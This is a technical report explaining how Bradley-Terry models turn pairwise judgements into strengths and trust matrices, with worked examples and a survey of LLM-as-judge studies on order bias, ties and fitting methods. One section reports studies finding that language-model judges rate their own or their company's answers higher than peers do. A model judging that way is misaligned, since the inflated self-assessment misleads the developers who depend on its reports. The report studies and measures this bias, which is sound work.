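# From pairwise judgements to a trust matrix: fitting strengths with the Bradley-Terry model and reading the scores

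## The task: from "this one is better" to a table of weights

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two things at a time. Someone says which thing is better in each of a series of pairs, and the model uses those choices to estimate a positive number for each thing, called its strength. The ratio of one thing's strength to another's gives the odds that the first beats the second. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes applications to chess results, journal citations, wine tastings and the choice of fonts. More recently, researchers have fitted the model to language models. In this report, the things being compared are candidates, and whoever chooses between them is the judge. A language model can be both at once. A comparison is one judgement by one judge on one pair, and it ends in a win, a loss or a tie.

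The idea had several inventors. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, treated each look at an item, such as a specimen of handwriting, as a slightly noisy reading of its excellence, so the better specimen usually wins but not always. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the formula now in use, to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the field as mostly dormant for about 25 years after that. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Thurstone's version, which assumes normally distributed noise, is also still used, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very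 similar results in practice.

### Why compare instead of giving marks

Asking people to compare two items directly can produce more accurate comparisons than asking them to score each item, even though scores carry more information and can be converted into comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested both methods on seven tasks, each with 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers gave a number for every item and others chose between two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between cities, the converted comparisons were wrong 46% of the time and the direct ones 17%. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. They were nearly equal for advertising taglines (31% and 29%), where no right answer exists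 and "error" means disagreement among the workers. Comparing was also quicker in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues explain the results by suggesting that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them privately.

Comparisons are still not always the better choice, because a single comparison gives only one bit of information. They advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons if their noise is low enough.

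Marks from language model judges also bunch together, which is a cruder defect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to mark chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the marks tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, with a tie still allowed, ties fell to 3.9%. Choosing by marks captured 21.1% of the gain that a perfect chooser would have over a coin toss, and choosing by comparison captured 61.2%. Both figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. Comparisons also did better in an earlier test by Raina and Gales, cited in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). They had ChatGPT-3.5 order 658 reading questions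 by difficulty, and the rank correlation with the reference order was 0.404 from comparisons and 0.183 from absolute judgements.

There is also good evidence for using absolute marks instead of comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Although 97% of the marks fell between 6 and 8, the ranking they produced agreed with human reviewers about as well as the ranking from comparisons did (rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41). Huang and Zhou then took all 11,513 scored submissions and adjusted the acceptance threshold so that each method rejected as many papers as the reviewers had. Marks then did slightly better than comparisons, at about a quarter of the cost. Comparisons can also be easier to fool. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi,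 Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that the judge was biased towards to the weaker answers, which flipped preferences in about 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with absolute scores.

So comparisons do not always give a better order than marks. The two main results probably differ because the judges faced different ranges of quality. The 232 papers ran from hopeless to excellent, and coarse marks can sort such a range, but two competent answers to the same prompt often get the same mark. Ranking language models mostly requires telling such answers apart. The correction based on the true rejection rate cannot be used there, because nobody has a true rate for kindness. Comparisons also help when there are several judges. Some judges mark more generously than others, but this does not affect a comparison because the same judge sees both candidates.

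How to summarise the verdicts depends on what they are for. Picking a winner takes only a ranking, and counting wins is often enough to produce one. A developer asking whether a cheap model is nearly as good as an expensive one needs the distance between them, which requires an assumption about how win rates translate into a scale. Some calculations need weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, for instance to decide how much each model's own opinion should count. Computing weights also requires deciding how steeply to favour strong models over weak ones.

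### The model, in two forms

Write s_j for the strength of candidate j. The model's single formula is

P(j preferred to k) = s_j / (s_j + s_k)

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a candidate that wins two times in three has odds of 2 to 1. Under the formula, the odds of j beating k are s_j / s_k. Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 give the same predictions as 400, 200 and 100.

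The second form uses logarithms. Let θ_j be the natural logarithm of s_j, the log-strength. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the log-odds of j over k are θ_j − θ_k, and solving for the probability gives

P(j preferred to k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − θ_k))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the two log-strengths are equal and flattens towards 0 and 1 as they move apart. The two forms are the same model, but the first is handier for weights and the second for distances, because equal steps in log-strength mean equal steps in log-odds anywhere on the scale. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints a 1952 passage in which Bradley and Terry advised basing any discussion of differences on the logarithms.

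The main consequence of the formula is that odds multiply along a chain. If a judge favours A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, then under the model the same judge must favour A over C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues retrace a 1955 argument by I. J. Good that derives the Bradley-Terry model from this multiplication rule. Real judges may not follow the rule, so it needs to be checked.

Leaderboards seldom print strengths. Most of them use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and is a log-strength in other units:

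Elo = 1500 + 400 × log10(s)

The 1500 is arbitrary and only the gaps carry meaning.

| Elo gap | Odds | Chance that the higher candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

"Elo" is also the name of a method that updates both items' ratings after each comparison. Huang and Zhou computed their ratings this way. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. Both methods use the same formula for the odds, and a table headed "Elo" may come from either.

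### Three assistants and ninety comparisons

In an imaginary example, assistant A judges itself and two other assistants, B and C. It compares each pair 30 times and never declares a tie.

| Pair | Result | Observed odds | Prediction from strengths 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 2 to 1 | 4/(4+2) = 2/3, or 20 wins in 30 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 2 to 1 | 2/(2+1) = 2/3, or 20 wins in 30 |
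| A against C | 24 to 6 | 4 to 1 | 4/(4+1) = 4/5, or 24 wins in 30 |

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce every result exactly. Three win rates have to be matched with only two free ratios, so an exact fit is possible here only because the invented numbers are consistent: A's odds of 2 to 1 against B, multiplied by B's odds of 2 to 1 against C, give A's odds of 4 to 1 against C. If A had beaten C by 20 to 10 as well, no set of strengths would have matched all three results, and the fitted strengths would have been a compromise (see "Fitting one judge's strengths").

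The example also shows why gaps in strength should be measured on a logarithmic scale. A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, yet in raw strength A leads B by 2 and B leads C by only 1. In log-strengths both gaps are 0.69. On the Elo scale, with C at 1500, B is at 1620 and A at 1741, so both gaps are about 120 points.

Single verdicts can still look incoherent. If A judged each pair only once, its three verdicts would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) about 18% of the time under the model, with a 4 in 45 chance for each direction. One such cycle is therefore no evidence against the model.

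A comes first in its own judgement. This may be because A is the best of the three or because it prefers its own style, and we can't tell which from these 90 comparisons.

### Two tables that are easy to confuse

We can compute A's preference matrix from the strengths. Each entry is the probability that A, as judge, prefers the row candidate to the column candidate.

| | over A | over B | over C |
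|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.33 | – | 0.67 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | – |

Entries that mirror each other across the diagonal sum to 1, because one of the two candidates has to win. The rows have no fixed sum. The table is for one judge, so if B and C also judged, each would have their own.

A trust matrix is a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, and the weights in each row sum to 1. Simply dividing each strength by their total of 7 gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 for judge A's row. If Luce's axiom holds, 0.57 is the chance that judge A would pick its own answer as the best of all three. The chance that it would prefer its own answer in a pairwise comparison is higher, at 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the opponent. The rows for B and C stay empty until those two have judged.

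### Who uses this, and for what

Many current uses stop before building a trust matrix. The LMArena leaderboard ranks language models by the votes of people who see two answers side by side. LitmusValues, the method in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), ranks values by how a language model prioritizes them, based on its choices in dilemmas that set one value against another.

The *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ranks people, companies and countries in a similar way. For countries, the researchers ask each model which of two it trusts more to be a force for good and, separately, whose growing influence it would welcome more. They present every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the country named first, and they exclude refusals. They then use a Bradley-Terry fit to give each country an Elo score.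 (The "strength" in their formula is the log-strength.) Each model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, is a separate judge, and its scores describe its own leanings, not the merits of the countries. Nearly a century earlier, Thurstone used comparisons between nationalities as a deliberately hard test of his law in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*.

The fullest example is *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), which uses the whole procedure to find which language models best live up to a given set of values, a question with no answer key. It sets out the values as a list of criteria, called a "constitution", for universal kindness or deep ecology, for example. Two models answer the same prompt, usually a question from the forum r/AskReddit, without knowing the criteria. A judge from the same group of models reads the criteria and both answers, then picks one or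 declares a tie. In the main experiment, eight models produced around 30,000 such comparisons per constitution across 1,000 prompts. *EigenBench* fits a separate set of model strengths for each judge, rescales each set into a row of the trust matrix, and combines the rows with EigenTrust, an algorithm that gives more weight to judges that score higher themselves. The result is a consensus score, one weight per model, reported in Elo form. A score of 1500 marks an exactly average weight, which is one eighth when there are eight models. A gap of 400 points means ten times the weight, which need not mean odds of 10 to 1 in a direct comparison.

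## Collecting the judgements

A Bradley-Terry fit starts from a list of results, and it cannot fix bad choices made while collecting them. Whoever collects the results must choose the judges, pairs, prompts, number of repeats and criterion, and decide whether to allow ties.

### Judges and pairs

The choice of judge can matter more than the number of verdicts, because collecting more verdicts reduces a judge's noise but not its systematic preferences. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that already had a human vote. They then fitted strengths for the nine chatbots from each judge's verdicts. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.89 for two judges, 0.67 for two more and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. With 25 verdicts per pair of chatbots, the two best judges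 reproduced the human preference on 22 of 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

A judge can agree with voters and still be wrong, and for a quality like kindness nobody can check in advance which judge to trust. That is a reason to use several, although doing so doesn't fully solve the problem. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges (0.78) did worse than either of the two best judges alone.

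The most thorough way to choose pairs is a round robin, which compares every candidate with every other. It gives direct evidence on each pair, which helps later when checking whether odds multiply along a chain. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the 37 models in the largest *EigenBench* run make 666.

Choosing pairs at random can require fewer comparisons, because the researcher can stop at any number, as long as the results link all the candidates together (see "Fitting one judge's strengths"). Random sampling can still favour some candidates. For example, Arena, which runs the LMArena leaderboard, deliberately shows its best models more often to improve its users' experience. Uneven sampling can shift the scores if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but otherwise does little harm (see "Checking whether one strength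 per candidate is enough"). A researcher can also choose each pair based on earlier results. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a rule that picks the comparison that would most reduce uncertainty about which candidates are in the top few.

The third design compares every new candidate with a fixed set of candidates, called anchors. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses this design to test translation between Japanese and English. Its 20 anchors, picked from nearly 200 models, have win rates that rise in roughly even steps from about 2% to 96%. A new model translates 70 items, and the judge compares each translation with those of all 20 anchors, which makes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. The benchmark then fits the new model's results together with the anchors' stored results. It leaves all other new models out of the fit, so adding one doesn't change another's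 score.

On the same 70 items, anchors need fewer comparisons than a round robin only above 41 candidates, even if we leave out the one-off comparisons among the anchors themselves. The difference is clearer when a candidate is added later. The 101st candidate needs 1,400 comparisons with anchors and 7,000 in a round robin. However, two new candidates are never compared directly with anchors, so the estimated gap between them depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply. Anchors also become outdated. The strongest of the 20 is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and if two newer models beat every anchor nearly every time, the results will hardly separate them.

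### Prompts, repeats, criteria and ties

The prompts have to be relevant to the criterion. Chang and colleagues got many ties for deep ecology because few questions from r/AskReddit relate to it. The choice of prompts can also change the ranking. When Chang and colleagues switched from r/AskReddit to opening prompts that volunteers had written for chatbots, Grok 4 rose from fourth to second of five models on kindness, and GPT 4.1 fell from third to last.

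The candidates can also write the prompts. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), by Margalit, Avram and colleagues, each of 12 models wrote 35 questions, and all 12 then answered and marked all 420. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher (out of 10) on their own questions, but the difference ranged from 0.41 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.47 lower for Grok 4.1 Fast.

A judge does not always give the same verdict when it repeats a comparison. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. Two runs of the same comparison disagreed between 0.13% and 9.7% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The disagreements were concentrated in close comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict varied at all,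 which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times on nearly nine in ten comparisons.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability. Over 50 trials on each of 29 tasks, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. But this was a hard test, with two small, older OpenAI judges, closely matched answers and the default temperature of 1. The order of the answers also changed between trials, so some of the flips are probably due to order bias. At temperature zero the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

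Repeating a comparison is worthwhile when that particular comparison matters. For estimating strengths, a new prompt usually helps more than a repeat. Ayyagari traced the uncertainty about neighbouring places on the leaderboard mainly to the limited sample of prompts, which would be a problem even with a perfectly stable judge.

The exact wording of the question is part of the criterion. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Averages over many comparisons seem less sensitive to wording. Chang and colleagues had five models each write a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles, and the standard deviation of a model's score across the five versions was at most 16 Elo points.

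If ties are forbidden, the judge must pick a winner even when it has no reason to prefer either answer. If ties are allowed, a tie may mean that the judge found the answers equally good, or that it found the criterion didn't apply to either. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the usual reading of a draw in votes on chatbots. Refusals need a rule too. In *JP-TL-Bench*, a candidate that refuses to translate loses the comparison, but if the judge refuses, the comparison is dropped.

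### How EigenBench collects its comparisons

*EigenBench* draws a prompt, two candidates and a judge at random, and only the judge sees the criteria. The judge reads one answer and writes a reflection on it alone, then does the same for the other. It then sees both answers together, along with its two reflections, and chooses between them. It is never told which models wrote the answers.

The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. The constitution for universal kindness has eight criteria, one of which asks for "actual caring rather than performative concern". The judge then compares the same answers in the opposite order. If its preference switches to the other candidate, Chang and colleagues record both verdicts as ties. If it has a preference in one order and declares a tie in the other, they leave both verdicts unchanged.

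They tested the reflection step on five judges and did not allow ties. In the table, each arrow runs from the rate without separate reflections to the rate with them. The first two columns of figures give the share of pairs in which the judge picked the same position in both orders.

| Judge | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
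| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.03 |
| GPT 4o Mini | 0.09 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.42 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.03 |

Two of the ten bias rates rose, but the total share of contradictory pairs fell for every judge, from an average of 32% to 21%. Cycles also became rarer for all five judges, though some of that fall may just reflect the fall in order bias. The test presents A before B, B before C and C before A, so a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle every time.

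Reflection seems to help, but it leaves about a fifth of the pairs contradictory. These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges.

### Order bias in newer judges

Order bias persists, but some judges now have very little of it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. With no order bias, the first answer would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. The judges that have a reasoning mode ran with it off, and their figures might be different with it on.

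These figures measure only the net lean. A judge that favoured the first answer on some prompts and the second equally often on others would score zero, so Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. For the 16 judges they tested this way, the median was 9% on these chatbot answers and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Han and Kim's figures for late 2026 are in the same range. Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent across the two orders on 89.4% of pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 78.5%, with the other three judges in between.

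A low figure on one task does not guarantee a low figure on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points in the test by Norman and colleagues. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of those pairs, and the one shown first both times in one pair.

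Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal order bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias of the 21 judges but also one of the highest rates of agreement with itself (0.992).

### Why a contradiction is not quite a tie

Like *EigenBench*, Han and Kim turn contradictions into ties, and so do Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*. This stops a judge from handing wins to whichever candidate came first. But a tie can then come from a judge that can't decide or from one with a strong habit of choosing by position.

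Suppose a judge would favour answer A over answer B at odds of 2 to 1 if order had no effect, but coming first triples an answer's odds. A's odds are then 6 to 1 when it comes first and 2 to 3 when it comes second. Over 35 prompts, each judged in both orders, A wins 30 times in first place and 14 times in second. Suppose also that the judge always repeats its verdict on the same input, and that moving an answer to first place never turns a win into a loss. Then A wins in both orders on 14 prompts, B wins in both on 5, and the verdicts contradict each other on the remaining 16.

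All 16 of those ties come from order bias. An unbiased judge that found 16 pairs too close to call would produce the same record, so a fit would give both judges the same tie parameter. The ties still carry some information, since order is most likely to change the verdict when the answers are close. But how close they have to be depends on how biased the judge is, so a high tie parameter doesn't show that a judge is cautious.

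The treatment of contradictions also changes the odds:

- **Contradictions as ties.** The decided prompts favour A by 14 to 5, or 2.8 to 1.
- **Ties as half a win for each side.** This is Han and Kim's method, and it gives 22 to 13, or 1.7 to 1.
- **One verdict per prompt, in random order.** *JP-TL-Bench* does this to save money, and on average it also gives 22 to 13.

None of these recovers the original 2 to 1. The model can instead include a term for order, so that the log-odds of the first answer j over the second answer k become θ_j − θ_k + β, where β measures the judge's bias towards the first answer. In the example this gives exactly 2 to 1, because tripling the odds in one order and dividing them by three in the other cancel out. *DIAL* (2026) traces such order terms back to work from 1977, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* fits one jointly with the quality of the answers. A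 single β assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair, which may not be true. Fitting β also requires the raw verdicts from both orders, so they are worth keeping even if the main analysis turns contradictions into ties.

### Judges that favour their own answers

In *EigenBench*, a model sometimes compares its own answer with another model's. As with assistant A, we can't tell from its verdicts alone whether it is biased towards its own answers or whether they are better. We also need another judge to compare the same answers.

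In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges ranked them, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the anonymity in *EigenBench* probably gives little protection against it. Most of the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* also gave themselves higher marks than their peers gave them, although some of that gap may come from differences in strictness. On questions with known answers, the peers' marks had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the marks models gave themselves.

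According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference bias and could make it worse.

Judges can also favour models from their own company. Han and Kim compared each judge's verdicts with human votes, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models by 0.17 relative to other companies' models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 0.19. But Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down by 0.14, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models while showing no clear preference for OpenAI's. These figures are measured against the preferences of human voters, who may be wrong.

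Other researchers think the problem is smaller. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a confound in the usual tests and estimate that dealing with it could cut measurement error by 89.6%. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters judge the same stories and found that they only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

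Self-preference is probably real for many current judges, but its size is uncertain, and judges sometimes underrate themselves instead. The simplest precaution is to leave out each model's verdicts on itself, as Margalit and colleagues do in their ranking, but this doesn't remove a preference for sibling models. "Combining the rows into one score" covers how self-judging affects the final result.

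### Many verdicts on the same two answers

With eight criteria and two orders, one judge in *EigenBench* produces 16 verdicts on a single pair of answers. These verdicts are not independent evidence about the two candidates, because they all concern the same two answers. If one candidate happened to write an unusually thoughtful answer to that prompt, most of the 16 will favour it. If the roughly 30,000 comparisons in the main kindness experiment include every criterion and both orders, they come from only about 1,900 readings of a pair of answers.

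Adding judges helps less than it appears to, for a similar reason. Han and Kim looked at the pairs on which three low-cost judges from different companies all picked a winner. All three disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of these pairs; if their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the human may have made an odd choice, and one human vote per pair isn't enough to tell which. Either way, the second and third verdicts add less information than the first.

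One remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit of evidence. Margalit and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its answers and marks. Even this may understate the uncertainty, because many of their 420 questions repeat or paraphrase one another. The section "How far the numbers can be relied on" discusses error bars of this kind further.

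## Fitting one judge's strengths

The usual way to fit the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. The method is easiest to follow for a single judge that never declares a tie, such as assistant A with its 90 comparisons.

### From the likelihood to the win totals

Let w_jk be the number of times the judge preferred j to k, n_jk the number of times it compared the two, and W_j the total number of wins for j. Each win of j over k has a probability of s_j / (s_j + s_k). If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these probabilities, with one factor per comparison. This product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is a sum over all ordered pairs:

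log-likelihood = Σ w_jk × ln[ s_j / (s_j + s_k) ]

For A's record, this comes to −62.4 if all three strengths are equal and −53.2 if they are 4, 2 and 1. The difference of 9.2 means the record is about 9,700 times as probable with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 as with equal strengths.

To find the maximum, write each logarithm in terms of log-strengths, as θ_j − ln(e^θ_j + e^θ_k), and collect the terms:

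log-likelihood = Σ W_j θ_j − Σ n_jk × ln(e^θ_j + e^θ_k)

Here the W terms run over candidates and the n terms over pairs. If θ_j rises slightly, the W terms grow at a rate of W_j. The n terms grow at a rate equal to j's expected wins, meaning the number of comparisons with each opponent times the chance of beating it. At the maximum these rates are equal, so every candidate j has to satisfy

W_j = Σ n_jk × s_j / (s_j + s_k)

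where the sum runs over j's opponents. In other words, each candidate's expected wins must equal its observed wins. With equal strengths, A's expected wins are 30 and its observed wins are 44, so its strength has to rise. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the expected wins are 20 + 24 = 44 for A, 10 + 20 = 30 for B and 10 + 6 = 16 for C, which match the observed totals.

The independence assumption is often false, for example when a judge gives 16 verdicts on the same two answers. This mainly makes the fitted strengths look more certain than they are (see "How far the numbers can be relied on").

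The equations use only the win totals and the number of times the judge compared each pair, not who beat whom. Suppose judge A had preferred itself to B in all 30 comparisons and B to C in all 30, but had preferred C to itself in 16 out of 30. The majority preferences now form a cycle, yet the win totals are still 44, 30 and 16, so the fitted strengths are still 4, 2 and 1. Their predictions are now badly wrong, but detecting this takes a separate check because it can't be seen from the strengths alone (see "Checking whether one strength per candidate is enough").

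Only the Bradley-Terry model has this property. Hamilton and colleagues retrace a 1963 proof by Bühlmann and Huber that if the win totals carry all the information about the strengths, then odds must multiply along a chain, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. So anyone who thinks that, for a given schedule, it matters which opponents a candidate beat as well as how many wins it has, has a reason to use a different model.

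In a balanced round robin, where the judge compares every pair equally often, the strengths have the same order as the win totals. If j is stronger than k, it has a better chance than k against every other opponent and a better than even chance against k itself, so its expected wins are higher, and its observed wins must then be higher too. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a test of 21 judges, in which a judge beats a test item if it correctly identifies a planted flaw. When every judge has attempted every item, the Bradley-Terry fit puts the judges in the same order as their raw scores and adds only the distances between them.

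Raw win totals can mislead when some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose judge A never compares itself with C, prefers itself to B in 20 comparisons out of 30, and prefers B to C in 60 out of 90. A then has 20 wins, B has 70 and C has 30, but the fitted strengths of A, B and C are again 4, 2 and 1.

### Computing the strengths

The win equations usually have no direct solution, because each strength depends on all the others. Zermelo's method is to guess the strengths and then improve the guess repeatedly. Taking s_j outside the sum in the win equation and dividing gives the rule

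new s_j = W_j / Σ [ n_jk / (s_j + s_k) ]

In the running example, all three strengths start at 1. The first round gives A a strength of 44 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1.467, B 1.000 and C 0.533. The second round gives A 44 / (30/2.467 + 30/2.000) = 1.620, B 0.946 and C 0.463, so A's strength is now 3.5 times C's. Each further round roughly halves the distance between this ratio and its final value of 4.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation so that wins are on top and losses underneath:

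new s_j = Σ [ w_jk × s_k / (s_j + s_k) ] / Σ [ w_kj / (s_j + s_k) ]

This rule updates one candidate at a time and uses each new value immediately. When the strengths start equal, A's first update gives (20/2 + 24/2) / (10/2 + 6/2) = 2.75. B's update then uses that value, and C's update uses the new values for both A and B. The table shows the ratio of A to B to C after each round, with C set to 1.

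| Round | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 | 3.58 : 2.18 : 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 | 4.06 : 1.98 : 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 | 3.99 : 2.00 : 1 |

Both methods reach the same answer, and Newman proves that his reaches it from any starting point, provided a maximum exists. In simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's rule took an average of 1,270 rounds to converge and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data, ranging from about 3 times on American football plays to 41 times on a survey in which people judged which of two faces looked older.

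*Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) extends the faster rule to contests with more than two entrants. In most of its data sets, a model fitted to the full rankings predicted new results better than one fitted to pairs extracted from those rankings. So if a judge has ranked five answers at once, fitting the ranking itself is probably better than splitting it into ten comparisons.

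Speed hardly matters for a few dozen candidates, and ordinary logistic regression is often the most convenient method because the log-strength form of the model is already a logistic regression. Each comparison becomes one row of data, with +1 in the column of the candidate shown first, −1 in the column of the other and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the first candidate wins and 0 if it loses. The fitted coefficients are the log-strengths. The regression should have no intercept unless the analyst wants to measure order bias, in which case the intercept is the β of the previous section. Kovuru and Jannu (2026) fit their model this way in *CoArena*, a design for ranking computer-using agents by votes. Their invented example of five agents and 211 votes converged in five steps. One trap is that some standard software, including the Python library scikit-learn, penalizes large coefficients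 by default, which pulls the strengths together.

The results determine the strengths only up to a common factor, so every method needs a convention for the scale. The simplest is to set one candidate's strength to 1. Newman makes the product of all the strengths equal 1, which turns the running example's 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5. Each strength is then the candidate's odds against an average opponent. But adding a weak candidate lowers the average, which raises everyone else's number even if none of their ratios change. Kovuru and Jannu limit this by centring their scale only on agents with at least 30 votes.

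### Undefeated candidates

Maximum likelihood sometimes has no finite answer. Hamilton and colleagues quote the condition for a finite answer, which L. R. Ford Jr published in 1957. It requires that, however we divide the candidates into two groups, some candidate in each group has beaten some candidate in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every candidate to every other.

The condition fails if the judge never compared anyone in one group with anyone in the other, because any ratio between the groups' strengths then fits equally well. It also fails if the judge did compare them but one group won every time, which makes the fitted ratio grow without limit. This happens most often when one of the groups is a single candidate that has won or lost all its comparisons.

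Suppose judge A prefers itself in all 60 of its comparisons with B and C, and prefers B to C in 20 of 30 comparisons. A maximum-likelihood fit would have to give A 60 expected wins, but any finite strength gives it fewer, because its chance of winning each comparison is below 1. The likelihood therefore keeps growing as A's strength grows. B is still twice as strong as C, but when we turn the strengths into weights, A gets 1 and the others get 0.

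Hamilton and colleagues point out that a limited number of results can bias the strengths fitted with the win equations, and that an old defence of the equations overlooks this. The defence is that nobody can claim, on the results alone, that a team should have expected to win more games than it did. An undefeated candidate is the extreme case, because if A wins 60 out of 60 comparisons, the equations imply that A can never lose.

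One response is to remove the candidates that cause the problem. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a data set on dominance for this reason. *RankJudge* dropped the 118 of 821 items on which all 21 judges had the same result, because those items can't help separate the judges. Removal doesn't help if we want to measure the undefeated candidate.

The alternative is regularisation, which adds a little information to keep the strengths finite. The simplest way is to add a pseudo-win, an invented fraction of a win, in both directions for every pair. With half a pseudo-win each way, A's record against B becomes 30.5 to 0.5. A more formal way is to use a prior, a distribution of how plausible different strengths are before any results are in. The fit then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior. Newman's prior treats every probability of beating an average opponent as equally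 likely. He notes that this has the same effect as giving each candidate two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Kovuru and Jannu instead subtract a penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared log-strengths from the log-likelihood.

All these choices sound modest, but for the undefeated A they give very different answers:

| Method | A's weight | Odds of A over B | Elo gap between A and B |
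|---|---|---|---|
| Half a pseudo-win each way per pair | 0.968 | 46 to 1 | 667 |
| Newman's prior | 0.970 | 49 to 1 | 675 |
| A tenth of a pseudo-win each way per pair | 0.993 | 226 to 1 | 942 |
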